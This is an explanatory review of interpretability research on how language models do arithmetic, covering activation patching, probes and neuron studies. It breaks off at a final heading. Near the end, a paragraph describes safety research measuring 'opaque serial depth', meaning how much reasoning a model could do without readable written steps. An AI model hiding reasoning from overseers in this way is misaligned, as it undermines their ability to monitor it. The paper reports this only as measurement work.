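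Suppose the clean problem is 5 + 3 = 8 and the corrupted one is 11 + 7 = 18, and two components each bring one of the numbers to the last position. Restoring only one number in the corrupted run gives 5 + 7 = 12 or 11 + 3 = 14, so neither restoration brings back the clean answer. Disrupting either number in the clean run is enough to lose that answer. For example, disrupting the first gives 11 + 3 = 14. So only disruption identifies the two components. The opposite happens if two components both signal addition and either signal is enough. Restoring one of them then brings back the clean answer, while disrupting one changes nothing.

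Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that changing one component at a time will systematically miss causes that duplicate each other. Usually this method underestimates such causes rather than missing them completely, because backup components tend to compensate only partly. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups restored about 70% of what was lost.

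Mueller also warns that effects do not always chain. For example, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save it. Similarly, one component can influence a second, and the second can influence the answer, without the first having any overall effect on the answer. A search that keeps only components with an overall effect on the answer can therefore miss early steps of a computation.

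### Rules for a usable pair

Both problems need the same number of tokens. If "gives away" replaced "buys", every later token would move one place to the right, and a state saved at "3" would be patched into the position of "away".

Numbers are harder to align because tokenisers split them differently. Llama-3 keeps up to three digits in one token, so 5, 47 and 250 take one token each. Gemma and Qwen models give every digit its own token, so replacing 5 with 47 adds a token. The numbers in GSM-Symbolic's toy template have one to three digits, so they would align in Llama-3, but they would align in Gemma only if the researcher also fixed the number of digits.

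Names also need to be the same length in tokens. For one task in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) checked that each name was a single token in every model they tested.

The two answers should be different single tokens, because the score compares logits for only one next token. In a model that splits numbers into digits, 81 and 88 both begin with the token "8", so the first token cannot distinguish them. Changing the operation can also leave the answer unchanged, as with 2 + 2 and 2 × 2.

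The model should normally solve both problems. The clean logit difference is then positive and the corrupted one negative, so the denominator of the score cannot be zero. Cheng and colleagues average the scores of individual pairs, so a single pair with a denominator near zero could distort the average. Requiring the model to solve both problems also limits how long they can be. Cheng and colleagues generated 3,600 problems from 1,200 templates, but kept to one or two steps because models often fail longer problems when they have to answer in a single forward pass.

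Finally, the set needs a balance of operations and patching directions. If the clean problem is always the one with "buys", its answer is always the larger, and a component that promotes large numbers would look like one that signals addition. Running each pair in both directions, so that each problem serves once as the clean one and once as the corrupted one, removes this bias. Zhang and Nanda did this with pairs of factual prompts.

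### Which variable a pair isolates

| Pair | Clean | Corrupted | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same numbers, another verb | Buys: 5 + 3 = 8 | Eats: 5 − 3 = 2 | Operation, answer | Numbers |
| Same verb, other numbers | 5 + 3 = 8 | 11 + 7 = 18 | Numbers, answer | Operation |
| Other numbers, same result | 25 + 7 = 32 | 14 + 18 = 32 | Numbers | Operation, answer |

In the first two rows, the answer changes along with the verb or the numbers. Patching a layer that only stores the final answer will therefore restore that answer in both rows, so neither row alone can show that a layer deals with operations or with numbers. A state that matters when the verb changes but not when the numbers change probably carries the operation, while one that matters in the second row but not in the third probably carries the result.

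To build a matched pair for a distractor, the researcher can replace it with a neutral clause of the same length. Deleting the remark about the five smaller kiwis would shift every token after it, including the question. "But five of them were a bit smaller than average" and "and some of them were a bit darker than average" both have ten words, so if each word is one token, the rest of the problem stays in place. This pair still changes two things, because only the first clause contains a number. Qu and Gomes's other neutral clause avoids this by keeping the distractor's number.

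### Tracing a sum through GPT-J

Stolfo, who led the 2022 study of how models respond to changed numbers, later used matched pairs to study models' internal computations. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) uses bare arithmetic questions rather than word problems. It has six templates for each of the four basic operations, such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" and "The sum of 11 and 7 is", and puts two solved examples before each question. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, the researchers generated 50 pairs per template and operation, or 1,200 in all. They kept the operands and results between 1 and 300 because GPT-J splits larger numbers into several tokens.

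They repeated the experiment on Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training in arithmetic. LLaMA's tokenizer makes each digit a separate token, so they used only questions with single-digit results for LLaMA 7B and Goat.

Besides its attention heads, each layer of such a model has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The researchers patched the output of one MLP, or of all the attention heads in one layer, at one position at a time. They did not use the logit-difference score. If r is the result of the problem that supplied the state, r′ the result of the problem that received it, and P and P* the probabilities before and after patching, their measure was:

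effect = ½ × [(P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′)]

In GPT-J, the effect was concentrated in the first-layer MLPs at the two operand positions, where the tokens differed, and in later layers at the last position. There, attention mattered in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs mattered around layers 19 and 20. This suggested that attention carries the operands to the end of the question and the late MLPs there produce the result.

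But the late MLPs could also have been passing on the operands, since changing the operands normally changes the result too. To separate these possibilities, the researchers used pairs with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries operands should still affect these pairs, while one that carries only the result should not. The table shows how much of the total effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale) came from those in the second half of the network at the last position.

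| Model and questions | Result changes | Result stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two operands | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, two operands | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B, two operands | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat, two operands | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands, after extra training | 24.7% | 13.6% |

The share fell sharply in all four models on two-operand questions, while the effect of attention in GPT-J peaked in roughly the same layers as before. This is good evidence that the late MLPs contribute the result, but the measure probably exaggerates the contrast. When r and r′ are the same number, the formula reduces to (P* − P)² / (2 × P × P*), which shrinks small effects much more than large ones. A patch that lowers the right answer's probability from 80% to 72% scores only 0.006. Stolfo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a measure based on log probabilities, which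 does not shrink small effects in this way. This distortion less easily explains the change in which layers matter. Among the MLPs at the last position, layers 19 and 20 had the largest effect when the result changed, and layers 14 to 18 when it did not.

Three-operand questions showed the same pattern more weakly. At first, Pythia answered only 0.9% of them correctly, and its late MLPs contributed little. After training on such questions, it answered 39.7% correctly, and the late MLPs became more important. But their share fell by only about half when the result stayed fixed, so here they may also carry a good deal of information about the operands.

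The researchers then checked whether the late MLPs matter for any answer that happens to be a number. They asked GPT-J questions that only require finding a number in the text, such as how many apples Paul has if he has 6 apples and 9 pens. The late MLPs' share was 8.7% on these questions and 4.2% on factual questions. In layer 19, half of the 400 most important neurons for sums in digits were also among the top 400 for sums in words ("two plus three"). The overlap was 22–23% for finding a number and no greater than the 10% expected by chance for factual questions.

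### Noise instead of a second problem

Some studies corrupt the clean problem by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the key tokens, so they don't need a second problem with matching tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with matched pairs on GPT-J's arithmetic. They drew 200 prompts, discarded those the model got wrong, and patched the MLPs at the last position.

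For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as adding noise. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. But on factual questions in another model, GPT-2 XL, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did. Researchers therefore can't correct for the choice of method by assuming that noise always blurs or always sharpens the result.

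Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens rather than adding noise where possible, because noise puts a model into states that ordinary text never produces. Some evidence comes from a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Certain attention heads normally put 58% of their attention on that name. When the researchers swapped the names in the text, the heads' attention followed the swap, but noise left it divided between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Templates are well suited to token replacement because any instance can serve as the corrupted version of another.

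The comparison also showed a weakness in the measure that Stolfo and colleagues used. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the late peak with it, and the peak was extremely pronounced, largely because the measure divides by the clean answer's probability in the corrupted run, which is usually tiny. If one patch raises that probability from 0.1% to 1% and another raises it from 0.1% to 5%, the relative increases are 9 and 49. The second patch still leaves the answer unlikely, so the location of the peak is better evidence than its height.

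### Changing one digit at a time

The arithmetic task in MIB takes the idea of controlled changes down to single digits. It has about 75,000 additions and subtractions of numbers with one or two digits, written in six templates. Each problem comes with several changed versions. For "The sum of 27 and 64 is", they are:

| Change | New sum |
|---|---|
| Random operands | 42 + 29 = 71 |
| Ones digit of the first number | 24 + 64 = 88 |
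| Ones digit of the second number | 27 + 61 = 88 |
| Tens digit of the first number | 47 + 64 = 111 |
| Tens digit of the second number | 27 + 44 = 71 |
| Carry from the ones column | 21 + 60 = 81 |
| Carry from the tens column | 77 + 64 = 141 |

Changing one digit can also change whether the addition carries. In 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so a 1 carries over to the tens. Replacing 27 with 24 removes the carry because the ones digits then add up to 8, whereas replacing it with 28 would keep the carry (28 + 64 = 92). A researcher who wanted to locate the ones digit alone would have to design the template so that either both problems carry or neither does.

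Mueller and colleagues also tested whether models represent the carry as a separate quantity. The sum 17 + 25 = 42 requires a carry, and 30 + 47 does not. If a model stores the carry somewhere, copying only that part of its state from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method, at its best layer, produced the predicted answer in only 65% of tests on Llama-3.1 8B, and results on Gemma-2 2B were at chance. The test left out sums that the models got wrong, so poor addition does not explain these results. The models may not use a carry, or they may store it in a form that these methods cannot isolate.

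The benchmark also compares methods for finding circuits, but it uses only Llama-3.1 8B for arithmetic because Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into digits and GPT-2 Small can hardly add.

### Faster approximations

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, and large models have too many connections between components to test each one. Many researchers therefore use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once. It calculates how fast the output changes in response to a small change in each internal state, then multiplies that rate by the difference between the clean and corrupted states.

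The estimate is exact only if the slope stays constant. If the output is the square of a state that moves from 1 to 2, it rises by 3, from 1 to 4. But the slope at the starting point is 2, so the estimated increase is only 2. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the main source of error is curvature in the rest of the network rather than in the patched component. They correct for it by adding a curvature term, which in this example equals the missing 1.

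The approximation's error on the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the largest and smallest true effects across fourteen combinations of model and task. For Llama-3.1-8B on a task with swapped names, a five-step version of the correction reduced the error from 19.8% to 3.5%. Such errors can change which components a study reports. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by the approximation.

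None of the tasks was a word problem or a sum, so these figures cannot be applied directly to them. On MIB's arithmetic task, circuits found with the better versions of the approximations behaved almost exactly like the full Llama-3.1 8B model. A reasonable compromise is to use the approximation to search for components and exact patching to confirm them. Zhang and Wang also provide a score that flags unreliable estimates. In one test, correcting only the flagged components achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

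### What filtering removes

Discarding the problems that a model fails makes patching results easier to interpret, but it changes what they describe. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 base problems and 80 of their 100 variants. Then in at least 10 pairs it solved the base problem but failed the variant, and those pairs produce the accuracy drop. A filter that requires both answers to be right removes all of them. The remaining pairs have no accuracy drop, so patching them can show how the model succeeds but not why it does worse on variants.

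Filtering for correct answers can also upset the balance between operations. Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-J got 82.8% of multiplications right but only 40.8% of divisions. They apparently kept the failures, since they also counted how often a patch turned a wrong answer into a right one. If they had required correct answers to both problems in a pair, and successes were independent, about 69% of the multiplication pairs and 17% of the division pairs would have survived. The surviving divisions would probably also have been the easier ones.

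Mueller and colleagues suggest extending their benchmark to failures. Qu and Gomes studied failures by pairing a neutral version of a problem, which the model solved, with a distractor version, which it failed. This design works because both versions have the same correct answer, so a copied state that restores that answer has repaired the solution. It would also work for pairs that differ in names. If the numbers differ, a state copied from the solved base problem may simply carry over the old answer, such as 8 when the model should be adding 11 and 7. A study of why new numbers cause errors would need pairs with different operands but the same result, where the model solves one problem and fails the other.

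## Where the operation is chosen and where the sum is done: a patching study

Cheng and colleagues used matched pairs to test when a model chooses an operation and when it performs the calculation. They studied Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, and had each model answer in a single forward pass. In all three, the operation reached the last position several layers before the calculation began. The researchers call this order "abstract-then-compute".

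### From the story to the answer

A language model wrote the 1,200 templates, 150 for each of eight expressions. Four expressions have one operation (x + y, x − y, x × y and x ÷ y), and four combine two additions or subtractions, such as x + y − z. The templates come in pairs with similar stories. In one pair, someone finds x seashells, then either finds y more or loses y to the tide. The researchers filled in common first names and whole numbers up to 50.

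They patched only the last position, where the model is about to answer. Every problem has a last position, so the two problems can differ in length. Patching at earlier positions would require problems of the same length.

The researchers also used logit attribution, which reads a state without changing anything. To produce its logits, a model rescales the final state at the last position and compares it with a stored vector for each token. Logit attribution makes the same comparison at an earlier layer. If h is the state there, LN the rescaling and W[t] the vector for token t, then:

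logit(t) = W[t] · LN(h)

A high value for "+" at a layer means the state there already favours that token, even if the model then writes a number.

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers. Its early layers favoured operators without distinguishing addition from subtraction. Around layers 13 and 14, attention brought in information that separated the two, and tokens such as "+", "plus" and "add" became more favoured in addition problems. Attention brought in the operands at layers 15 and 16, and the MLPs began to promote the answer at layer 18. Patching showed the same order. Its effect began to rise at layer 13 when the two problems used for patching differed in their operation, and rose at layers 15 and 16 when they differed in their numbers. In the latter case, the effect of the MLPs peaked at layer 18.

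| Model | Total layers | Operation | Calculation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 13–14 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 18–20 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 29–32 | 36 |

These layers show when information reaches the last position, which may be later than when the model computes it. Llama-3 could have identified the operation earlier, at the verb or in the question, and layers 13 and 14 may only have copied it to the last position. Patching only the last position cannot show whether this happened.

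### Patching 5 + 3 into 11 − 7

If the model chooses the operation and does the sum in separate stages, a state from the right layer should carry the operation without its numbers. To test this, the researchers ran Llama-3 on a problem equivalent to 5 + 3 and copied its last-position state, one layer at a time, into a run on one equivalent to 11 − 7. The first problem's answer is 8 and the second's is 4. The model should answer 18 only if it applies the first problem's addition to the second problem's numbers.

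| Layer copied | What the state should carry | Predicted effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | Addition | 18 becomes more likely | 18 rose from layer 13 and peaked at 14 |
| 15–16 | Addition, with 5 and 3 arriving | 8 replaces 18 | 18 fell and 8 kept rising |
| 18 | Everything needed for 5 + 3 | 8 | 8 levelled off near certainty |

The mixture is possible because the patch changes only the last position. After the researchers overwrite that position at layer 14, the tokens "11" and "7" still have their original states, and attention in the next two layers can move the numbers to the last position. By layer 18 this movement has stopped, so the copied state determines the answer. The pattern was the same for other combinations of operations and in both Qwen models.

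The result at layer 14 is the most informative, because a state that merely contained the first problem's answer would have produced 8. But the researchers tracked log-probabilities, and a rise in the log-probability of 18 doesn't mean the model would have answered 18. The answer 8 also began to rise at layer 13, before its operands should have arrived. Some information about the numbers may arrive early, or 4 may have lost probability, which then had to go to other answers. Tracking an unrelated number, such as 12, would show how much of the rise is specific to 18 and 8. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) includes controls of this kind in a related experiment, where it also copies activations from a different sum and activations of randomly chosen neurons.

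### From letters to numbers

Cheng and colleagues also copied states from problems that contain no numbers. The source problem might say that someone has x apples and gives away y, so the answer is x − y. The receiving problem is equivalent to 5 + 3. If the copied state carries subtraction, the model's answer should shift from 8 towards 2, and the 2 can't have come from the source problem.

In Llama-3, the probability of 2 began to rise at layer 13. It peaked at layer 15, where it passed that of 8, so the patch changed the model's answer from 8 to 2. It then declined, as expected, since later states in the source run increasingly prepare the model to write the letter "x". States from multiplication and division problems also changed the answers to addition problems.

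The effect was nearly the same whether the two problems came from a pair of similar templates or from templates chosen at random, so the state does not work only within one story or only alongside a particular verb. The source run also had "x" as its next token, yet its middle layers already encoded the operation that would come after "x".

This is good evidence that the models represent an operation in a form that carries over between stories and between letters and numbers, and that later layers can apply it to whatever operands are present.

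### An operation or a structure?

The researchers describe the copied state as an abstraction of the problem, such as x − y. A simpler possibility is that it contains only a cue to subtract, and later layers take the numbers in the order they appear. The state would then not need to represent how the quantities in the story are related.

The one-step results fit both accounts. Order doesn't matter in addition and multiplication, and in the subtraction and division templates that the researchers print, the first number is always the one to subtract from or divide. A model could therefore get from 5 and 3 to 2 using only a cue to subtract and the order of the numbers. The logit attribution results also seem to reflect a cue, since they detect a preference for words and signs that name an operation.

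A source problem with its numbers in the opposite order could separate the two accounts. Suppose it says that Tom gave away x of his y apples, leaving y − x, and the receiving problem is 9 + 4. A state that represents y − x should push the model towards 4 − 9 = −5, whereas a cue only to subtract should push it towards 9 − 4 = 5.

Problems with two operations could also help, because x + y − z and x − y + z contain the same operations in a different order. With 9, 4 and 2 they give 11 and 7, and an unordered pair of cues could not lead to both answers. Cheng and colleagues patched two-operation problems in both Qwen models, leaving out Llama-3 8B because it solved only 16.5% of them. They do not discuss whether patching preserved the order of the operations. Evidence that it did would still be limited, because a list of signs in reading order is enough for all four of their two-operation expressions.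 The problem about Janet's eggs, (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, also requires knowing that the multiplication applies to everything before it.

It is also unclear how a model arrives at the cue. It might work out what happens in the story, or it might have learned that "buys" usually means addition. If Tom has 8 apples after buying 3, he started with 8 − 3. Using this as a source problem would show whether the state at layers 13 and 14 follows the verb or the relationship between the quantities. In a similar template printed in the paper, someone with x gigabytes free saves y gigabytes of photos, and the question is how much space remains. The paper lists this as an addition problem and its partner, in which the storage grows, as subtraction. If the experiment used the same labels, it tested this pair under the wrong operations.

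Qu and Gomes provide some evidence that a larger model represents more than a cue. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one piece of information from a model's internal state, on Llama-3.3-70B's states just before its answers to GSM-Symbolic problems. By layer 22 of 80, the probes' accuracy at identifying the names and objects in the story had fallen from 78% to 53%, close to chance. The operators became easier to read at about the same layer, but the operands became readable only at layer 40, the same order as in the smaller models.

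The most relevant experiment uses pairs of problems in which one needs an extra step. The researchers gave the model the longer problem, followed by a written solution that was complete only for the shorter one. They then replaced the model's state at the end of that solution with the state from a run on the shorter problem, and measured whether the model became ready to stop and give its answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect was 0.08 at layer 30 and 0.88 at layer 36.

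To detect that a solution is complete, a model has to compare the steps it has written with the steps the problem needs, which requires more than a cue for one operation. But the comparison may happen elsewhere in the network, and the copied state may contain only the result, a signal to stop. The experiment therefore suggests that the model represents a plan somewhere, but it does not show that the plan is in the copied state.

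Qu and Gomes also criticise the earlier study for relying on synthetic problems, direct answers and successful solutions. The last point matters most for accuracy drops, because Cheng and colleagues' patching does not compare base problems with variants, or solved problems with failed ones. The patching also treats each layer's attention and MLP as single blocks, so it does not identify the heads that move the operation or the neurons that do the sum.

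### How the sum gets done

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) examines the calculation stage in more detail, using bare sums such as "Calculate: 147 + 562 =". Yan patched the last position's state from one sum into another, using only sums that Llama-3-8B answered correctly. Patching at any layer up to 16 never transferred the first sum's answer, but patching at layer 17 or later always did. Switching off attention from layer 18 to the end left at least 99.9% of the answers correct, while switching it off from layer 17 left almost none correct.

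By layer 17, then, the last position has all the information needed, and the MLPs can finish the computation without further information from the rest of the prompt. This agrees closely with the word-problem results. Yan numbers the layers from 1. If the word-problem study numbers them from 0, as is common, Yan's layer 17 is that study's layer 16, where the transfer of the operands finishes.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the later MLPs in the same model. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the last 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of its arithmetic. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and promotes the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron adds a little to the logit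 of 158, and together they make it the most likely answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a general algorithm or a memorised table of sums.

The researchers tested the idea by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums that fit its pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and had less effect on other sums. Several other types still supported each answer, so accuracy did not collapse. When the researchers removed neurons of all the types relevant to a particular sum, the model failed much more often than when they removed the same number of unrelated neurons.

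About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important for that operation alone. This plausibly explains the order of the stages, because the operation has to be available before the neurons specific to it can respond.

Sums the model got wrong matched slightly more relevant neurons than sums it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of them. Instead, the matching neurons gave the correct answer less support in total. A mechanism like this could make one instance of a template harder than another, even when their numbers are the same length, because success depends on how well the learned patterns cover each sum.

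Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A number's internal state turned out to be close to a weighted combination of nine quantities. One is the number a itself, and the others are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

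Each value of T works like a clock face with T hours. On the ten-hour face, every step is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 6 (216 degrees) and 59 is at 9 (324 degrees). Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, so the hand points to 5, the last digit of 95. The hundred-hour face gives the approximate size of the sum. The researchers call the representation a helix because a straight line and several circles together form a kind of spiral.

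To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they patched in the nine-part approximation instead of the real state. This raised the correct answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real state and 3.1 for a polynomial with as many terms. The approximation did less well for multiplication by 1.5, raising the logit by 5.2 compared with 7.9 for the real state, so the helix is probably not the whole representation.

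In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two numbers to the last position, MLPs 14 to 18 build a helical representation of the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. This helps explain why Stolfo and colleagues also saw a change in GPT-J's MLPs between layers 18 and 19.

The two accounts are less opposed than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 is a heuristic, but its response also repeats every ten numbers, like one component of the helix. They differ on whether such parts amount to an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark believe they do, but could not isolate the step that turns the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum. The sum's helix also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. For the Llama models, the evidence for a collection of heuristics is currently stronger.

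A similar division of labour appears in a larger commercial model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one estimating the size of the sum and another determining its last digit. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it computed the sum. Anthropic warns that its tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

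### Passing results between operations

In the word-problem study, a state copied into another problem kept the same layer, position and role. In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) asked whether the result of one operation can also become the input to a different one.

The researchers began with an experiment much like the patch from 5 + 3 into 11 − 7. One prompt contains a table of people and asks for Alice's job. The other contains a different table and asks for Bob's city. They copied a state from the middle of the first run into the second, and the model answered with Alice's city, as given in the second table. This happened every time in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, and 83% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. The state evidently indicated which record to read, and the receiving prompt supplied the question and the data.

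The researchers then used separate tasks to locate three operations: looking up a value, adding and comparing. Copying the raw result of one operation into another never worked, so they fitted one map to read a value from the first operation's state and another to write it in the form the next operation uses. They fitted each map only on its own task, not on the combined one. With these maps, the three links between operations that they tested succeeded in 84% to 95% of cases.

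This qualifies the idea of a transferable state. An operation can move directly between two word problems because both use it in the same way, but even within one model, a number retrieved by a lookup apparently has a different form from one ready to be added.

The linked operations could also solve a new kind of problem that requires looking up a sensor's reading, adding a correction and comparing the total with a threshold. In Qwen, the chain gave the right answer in 81% of 150 cases. It was right in all 100 cases where the total and the threshold differed, but in only 42% of those where they were equal. When the researchers redirected the lookup to another sensor, the answer changed as it should in 99% of cases, so the chain was using the value it had looked up.

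Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models rely on the same small part of the state when nobody intervenes. They exchanged only that part between two prompts with different answers, which switched the answer in 89% to 99% of cases in Qwen and Gemma. Exchanging everything else switched it in less than 1%. The three operations therefore seem to be part of the models' normal computation.

The order of the operations, however, came from outside the forward pass. In most experiments, the researchers specified it. In one experiment, Qwen wrote the order itself, correctly for all 400 questions, and a separate program then ran the operations one at a time. When Qwen had to answer the sensor problems in a single forward pass, it got 33% right, about the same as guessing among "higher", "lower" and "equal".

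## Adding steps, with and without written working

Models can solve much longer problems when they write out their working than in a single forward pass, but most still lose accuracy as problems get longer. Every extra step is another chance to make a mistake, and without written working, the number of layers also limits how many steps they can do in sequence.

### One clause more, one clause fewer

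To test the effect of length, Mirzadeh and colleagues made an easier version of GSM-Symbolic by taking one clause out of each problem, and two harder versions by adding one or two. Their example asks what a 60-minute phone call costs:

| Version | Pricing | Cost | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clause fewer | $0.60 a minute | 60 × 0.6 = $36 | 1 |
| GSM-Symbolic | $0.50 a minute after the first 10 minutes | 6 + 50 × 0.5 = $31 | 4 |
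| One clause more | $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes | 6 + 7.5 + 35 × 0.3 = $24 | 7 |
| Two clauses more | 25% off any bill over $10 | 24 × 0.75 = $18 | 8 and a comparison |

The researchers note that a clause does not always add just one step. Here, the first two clauses each add three operations. The last adds only one, but the solver also has to check whether the discount applies.

The next table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across sets of problems in brackets.

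| Model | One fewer | GSM-Symbolic | One more | Two more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 93.6 (1.7) | 92.7 (1.8) | 95.4 (1.7) | 94.0 (2.4) |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 (1.6) | 94.9 (1.9) | 93.9 (2.6) | 88.0 (3.4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 (1.6) | 91.7 (2.0) | 81.1 (3.1) | 72.4 (4.6) |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 84.4 (2.4) | 79.1 (3.0) | 68.1 (4.8) | 41.8 (6.0) |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.3 | 62.3 (2.7) | 50.0 (3.5) | 24.5 (4.3) | 10.8 (3.6) |

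Any solver that makes mistakes will get fewer problems right as steps are added. If it gets each step right with probability q, and its errors are independent, it gets n steps right with probability qⁿ. If every clause added the same number of steps, accuracy would fall by the same fraction with each clause. GPT-4o-mini fits this pattern over the last two clauses, with relative drops of 12% and 11%. Gemma2-9b-it's relative drops grew over the three clauses, from 6% to 14% to 39%.

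Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall faster as problems got longer, and took this as support for their view that models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. The same result could occur if later clauses added more steps than earlier ones. But for this to explain Gemma2-9b-it's results at a constant error rate per step, the last clause would have to add about three times as many steps as the one before it, and in the phone problem it adds the fewest. Later clauses may instead require harder steps, since they can involve conditions and percentages, or the model may become less reliable at each step as the problem gets longer.

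Faulty problems can explain only a little of the decline, because o1-preview solved 94% of the problems in the longest version. Arithmetic errors may explain more. The share of correct equations in Gemma2-9b-it's responses fell from 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic to 97.1% on the longest version. If a typical solution grew from four equations to eight, the chance of getting all of them right would fall 14 points, from 93% to 79%. The model's accuracy fell by 37 points.

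OpenAI trained o1-preview to write long chains of thought, and its accuracy did not fall. The accelerating decline was therefore not common to all language models, even in 2024.

For most models, scores also vary more on the longer versions, partly because chance variation is largest when accuracy is near 50%. Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.3 was far below that on the longest version, where it solved only 10.8% of the problems, and its standard deviation fell from 4.3 to 3.6 points. Other weak models' scores also varied less.

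Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, generated from 50 templates that were not used in the test. The model then did slightly better on test problems with one extra clause and worse on those with two. Putting solved problems with one extra clause in the prompt did not improve results on problems with two either. The team inferred that more training data would not improve reasoning, but one small model and 50 templates are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

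### What the written steps do

All these models wrote out their working, so each forward pass had to do only a small part of the problem. The scores therefore do not measure how many steps a model can take in a single pass.

A model could also settle on an answer first and write working to match. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) tested this on short chains of equations. In one problem, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and the model has to find A. Three worked examples showed the models how to write a solution, which for this problem means repeating the equations, working out that B = 5, and substituting it to find that A = 6. The models solved nearly all the problems.

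The researchers trained linear probes to read the values of A and B from the models' internal states at every layer and token. Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing its working, the best probe read B correctly in 50.5% of cases and A in 17.9%. During the working, the best probe for each value was at least 97% accurate. The other eight models showed the same pattern. Some had partly worked out B while reading the problem, but none had reliably worked out A.

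Activation patching gave a similar result. The team copied states between runs on problems with different answers, such as one where A is 7 and another where A is 6. States from the working could change Qwen's final answer to the other problem's answer, while states from the original question had little effect. The states that had an effect came from the current equation, the most recent equation that stated the necessary sum, or the most recent one that gave a necessary value.

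This is good evidence that the models did these sums as they wrote. It is weaker evidence about how the models chose what to write, because the researchers held the earlier text of the solution fixed while they patched. The researchers also warn that a model may answer very simple questions without needing its written working.

Models may select which sums to do before doing them. When Kudo and colleagues added an unnecessary equation, C = 4 + 5, no probe read the value of C with more than 44% accuracy at any point, so Qwen apparently did not compute it, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read. The result was similar with 50 varied examples in the prompt, so the model had not simply learned which position to ignore.

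Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of planning with iGSM, a generator of synthetic school math problems in which quantities depend on one another in a graph. According to Kudo and colleagues, the model identified in advance which quantities the answer would require and tracked those it had already computed. They add that the study did not test whether this information caused the model's answers.

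### Why depth limits a single pass

When a model has to answer without written working, it must complete every step within its layers. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, at the same position or at earlier ones. In the phone problem, the model needs the total before it can compute the discount, so if the total becomes available at layer 20, the discount has to come at layer 21 or later, however long the prompt is. The longest possible chain of dependent steps is therefore the number of layers in the model divided by the number of layers each step takes.

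Llama-3 8B began the calculation for one-step word problems only at layer 18 of 32. That leaves few layers for a second calculation that depends on the first, which may be why the model solved so few two-step problems.

However, a problem with many operations may not need a long chain of sequential steps. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven steps in a row, but a network can add four pairs at once, then add the four results in two pairs, then add the last two, which takes three rounds. The number of clauses or operations in a problem can therefore be much larger than the depth it requires.

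Some AI safety researchers use the longest possible chain of steps to estimate how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. A 2026 Google DeepMind paper proposed measuring the longest path through a computation that avoids any readable intermediate result, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on that proposal. If written working counts as readable, the path continues through the hidden states between layers and ends at each written token.

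### A small model that learned to go step by step

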